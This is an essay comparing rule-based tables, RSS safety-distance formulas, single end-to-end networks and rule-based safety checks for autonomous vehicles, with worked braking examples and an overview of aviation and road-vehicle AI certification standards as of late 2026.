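For decisions, Mobileye relies on proof instead of mileage. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz et al. introduced in the same 2017 paper, is a set of driving rules that turns tort law's "duty of care", the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, into formulas. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, though the car may still be in one, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop a neighbour from hitting it. The rules assume the worst of other drivers within fixed limits, such as how hard the car ahead can brake, instead of trying to predict what they will do.

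One rule sets the distance to the car ahead. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, use this version:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,\delta - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f}$$

Here v is the car's own speed, a is the deceleration it can count on, δ is the delay before its brakes act, and v_f and a_f are the speed and hardest deceleration of the car in front. If v = 20 m/s, v_f = 16 m/s, a = 5 m/s², a_f = 8 m/s² and δ = 0.5 s, the safe distance is 40 + 10 − 16 = 34 metres. Only the gap and the two speeds vary, so a table with 100 values for each could store the whole rule in a million entries.

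The proof assumes these inputs are correct. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), if all road users stay within the assumed limits and the car perceives them accurately, only a sensing failure can lead to an accident. In the example, if the software estimates the front car's speed at 20 m/s instead of 16 m/s, the rule permits a gap of 25 metres, which is nine metres too short.

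The fixed limits can be wrong too. If worn tyres reduce the car's own braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the safe distance rises to 44 metres. A designer could assume the worst value for every limit, but the car would leave such large gaps that other drivers would keep cutting in. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) identifies this conflict between safety and usable driving as a major obstacle to proofs with RSS.

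### What a short list of numbers leaves out

Many driving decisions depend on things that nobody has included in the state. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, gave examples in an October 2025 talk, transcribed in CEO Interviews' *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). In one, a car on a two-way road moves into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. Whether that is sensible depends on the puddle, how far ahead the car can see and whether anything is coming. In two others, the car waits for chickens that are crossing the road, and reverses and drives around geese that are standing still. A designer could add the depth of the puddle, the viewing distance and the animals' intentions to the state, but each new input multiplies the size of the table, and other situations will need more inputs.

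Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service and competes with Tesla, agrees. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that driving is not a task where "you can just enumerate a set of variables". Programmers of early systems chose what to record about a vehicle, such as its type, speed and turn signal. Waymo's network now learns what to record about each object, which for a pedestrian might include the position of the head, arms and legs.

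Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) explain in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that training uses the error in the final action to adjust every layer back to the input, so the network keeps whatever helps it drive. Waymo trains its modules together in this way, so a system can have modules and still learn what passes between them. A lookup table cannot use what such a network learns, because a table can have only a few inputs and each needs a fixed physical meaning. Corso and colleagues get part of the benefit by using their table's costs to identify dangerous misses and training a detector on them, but the detector still passes on only a fixed list of values.

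Elluswamy also objects that the interface between perception and planning loses information, including how uncertain each estimate is. This applies less to ACAS X, which averages its costs over a probability distribution over possible states. But no table can guarantee that this distribution is right. Miao and colleagues' controllers were safe whenever they received the true state, but mostly failed in fog and rain when they received a network's estimates. A single network would have faced the same fog and rain, so the result does not show that it would have done better.

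Nebot and Berrio Perez add that engineers can spend years writing rules for rare situations. They report that in 2024 Tesla replaced thousands of lines of such rules with one network. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British company Wayve, similarly says that competitors that use a network for each component still have "a lot of hand interfaces" between components. The criticism of handwritten rules does not apply to a table filled by dynamic programming, since nobody writes its entries by hand. But such a table needs a model of how the state changes, and a pedestrian's movements are much harder to model than an aircraft's.

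### Training and inspecting a single network

Elluswamy concedes that a single network is difficult to build. Thirty seconds of input from Tesla's cameras is about two billion tokens, the units of data that a network processes, and the network must reduce these to two tokens, one for steering and one for acceleration. He also calls this the curse of dimensionality. Tesla addresses it by selecting rare and informative scenes from its customers' driving.

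To help with debugging, Tesla also makes the network output the objects around the car, the road boundaries, the traffic lights and plain-language explanations. The network's action does not have to depend on these outputs, whereas a table's action depends only on the recorded state. The network could mark a pedestrian correctly and still steer as if the road were empty.

Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, argue that adding data is a very slow way to make rare failures disappear. In deep learning, the training error typically shrinks with the amount of data raised to a power of 0.1 or less. At 0.1, reducing the error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ takes about 10⁴⁰ times as much data and as many parameters. They give several reasons:

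- A rare scene, such as a motorcyclist lying in the road, hardly affects the average error that training minimises.
- A recording shows one way to drive through a scene when several would have been fine.
- The network can learn a shortcut, such as stopping whenever the surrounding cars stop.

Training error is not the same as the crash rate, and Mobileye sells the competing design. The argument also counts against the perception network in front of a table, since Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's main example is a model that overlooks people whose head or legs are hidden. A separate detector does have one advantage, because people can label every object in its training pictures, while a recorded drive shows only what the driver did. Tesla also gets some of this advantage by training its network on the extra outputs.

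### A learned driver with a rule-based check

Several companies now combine the designs, using a learned network to drive and a separate program to check each action before the car carries it out. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a validation layer, itself partly AI, that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law and blocks those that fail. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo gave no measurements to support this, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo promotes favour its own head start.

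NVIDIA and Mercedes use a monitor that tracks the confidence of the learned driving system and switches to a conventional rule-based system when confidence drops, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. The monitor can miss errors because a network can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar input, as Valentin and colleagues warned about runway detection.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues published the details of their check, which they attached to an already trained driving network without changing it:

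1. The network receives camera, lidar and radar data and proposes a steering command and a throttle or brake command.
2. The check reads the radar data and some of the network's by-products: the detected objects, a map of the scene from above and the planned path.
3. Five rules turn these into limits on the two commands. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at high speed.
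4. If the proposed commands are within the limits, they pass unchanged. Otherwise the check substitutes the nearest permitted ones.

Suppose throttle and brake share one scale, from 1 (full throttle) to −1 (full brake). If the network outputs 0.3 and the obstacle rule caps the value at −0.4, the car brakes at −0.4 and keeps the network's steering. An engineer can trace each intervention to the rule that caused it.

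On a simulated benchmark of unfamiliar situations, the check raised the success rate by 15% and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. The overall driving score did not change.

How much a check can catch depends on where its perception comes from. The red-light rule gets the colour of the light from the network, so it does nothing if the network fails to detect the light. The obstacle rule is more independent, because a radar echo from a solid object on the planned path triggers it even if the network has not recognised the object. Restricting the rule to the planned path keeps the car from braking for parked cars at the kerb, but the network supplies that path. When the path bends around an obstacle, the rule narrows the strip of road it covers to avoid blocking the manoeuvre, so it relies on the network having planned a safe one.

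Unreliable perception can also distort the rules. *InterFuserDVS* (2026) describes a check that acts on a red or yellow light when the network gives it a probability above 70%. A false detection could hold the car at a junction forever, so the check lets the car cross after 50 seconds at a standstill. The car would therefore also cross at a real light that stayed red for a minute.

According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), published work on single networks still offers benchmark gains rather than formal guarantees, and practical systems will probably need checks of this kind. The check is stronger if it uses a sensor that the driving network does not control. The distance rule needs only a gap and two speeds, which a radar and the car's own instruments can measure. Similarly, a learned network could plan a drone's flight while an ACAS X table, fed by transponder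 replies, overrides the network near other aircraft. In both cases the table is small, engineers can inspect all of it, and its input does not come from a learned network.

### Comparisons on the same task

No published driving experiment seems to compare a table or fixed rules behind learned perception with a single network, using the same sensors, training data and routes for both. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, Kapse (2026) identifies the lack of direct comparisons and common benchmarks as a gap in the field. Kapse proposes twelve yes-or-no criteria for choosing a design and tests them on ten existing systems. In seven cases, the criteria fully or partly matched the design the engineers had used, but this does not show whether the engineers chose well.

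Company crash statistics don't establish which design is safer. Nebot and Berrio Perez report Tesla's figure of about 5.1 million miles per major collision with its supervised driving system engaged, compared with 0.7 million for the US average. But that average includes many old cars without safety technology, and the advantage shrinks from about 7 times to 1.7 when the comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves with the safety features active. A human also supervises the system, so the figure reflects the network and the driver together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes, but that comparison is also with human drivers. The two companies use different sensors and maps, so even a fair comparison of their crash rates would not isolate the effect of the design.

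Smaller tasks have been compared directly, with mixed results. Grandien and colleagues' network trained on images clearly beat their rules applied to a learned detector's output at Boxing. Kordjamshidi and colleagues' logic program beat the language model on tax amounts but did not on questions without arithmetic. Fixed rules seem to help most when the decision involves exact calculation, and to hurt when the step before them loses information.

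A developer can run the missing comparison for a particular machine, in simulation or on a test track with reference sensors, by driving the same scenarios in three ways:

| What drives | What a failure indicates |
|---|---|
| Table with the true state | The state leaves out something that matters, or the table is wrong |
| Table with the network's estimates | If the table passed with the true state, the perception is at fault |
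| Single network trained on the same recordings | The network has not learned the task from this data |

The tests of Miao and colleagues already provide the first two results for their controllers. If the table fails even with the true state and the designer cannot fix it by adding one or two inputs, better perception will not help, and the table can at most serve as a check. If the table passes with the true state but fails with the estimates, testing the single network shows whether the pictures contain enough information to do better. If the single network does no better, the designer can keep the table without losing performance, and people can inspect its decisions. The tests have to include rare scenarios, since both designs will probably do well on an empty road.

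### What certifiers ask for in late 2026

Aviation authorities have already accepted a table in ACAS Xa, whose inputs come from transponders rather than a learned network. Conventional certification traces each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes how machine learning instead infers a function from data, so that no line of code corresponds to "detect a glider". New guidance for learned components is still in progress.

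The European regulator EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them (Level 2). A network that flies an aircraft without human supervision goes beyond both levels. On 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), EASA opened a consultation on proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as its response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The specifications are not yet binding. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the separate fields of aviation.

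The industry standard for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning has two names, ED-324 and ARP6983, because the European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE are writing it together. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, listed 31 December 2026. Both dates are plans, so an assessor who sees a reference to ED-324 should ask whether it means the draft or a published edition.

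In December 2024, the international standards body ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full standard. The older ISO 26262 covers hardware failures and software bugs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car can satisfy it completely and still crash because software that runs without faults makes a bad decision.

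Both designs contain a learned part, so keeping the table does not exempt a developer from any of this guidance. It does change what evidence the developer can offer:

| Evidence | Table | Learned estimator in front of it | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list of inputs with the resulting action | Yes | No | No |
| Check of a safety rule on every entry | Yes | No | No |
| List of every decision that an update changes | Yes | No | No |
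| Error limit in metres or degrees, tested against a reference sensor | Not needed | Yes, where such a sensor exists | Only for extra outputs, which the action may ignore |
| Proof for the whole loop, including the camera | With the estimator | Only for tiny pictures and very few state variables | The same |

In the fourth row, the table helps with the learned part. With a single network, the developer has to show that the network drives safely, and people can disagree on what that means in a given scene. A table lets the developer give the estimator a narrower requirement, such as the distance limit for the braking car, which a test engineer can check on every recorded frame using an accurate reference sensor.
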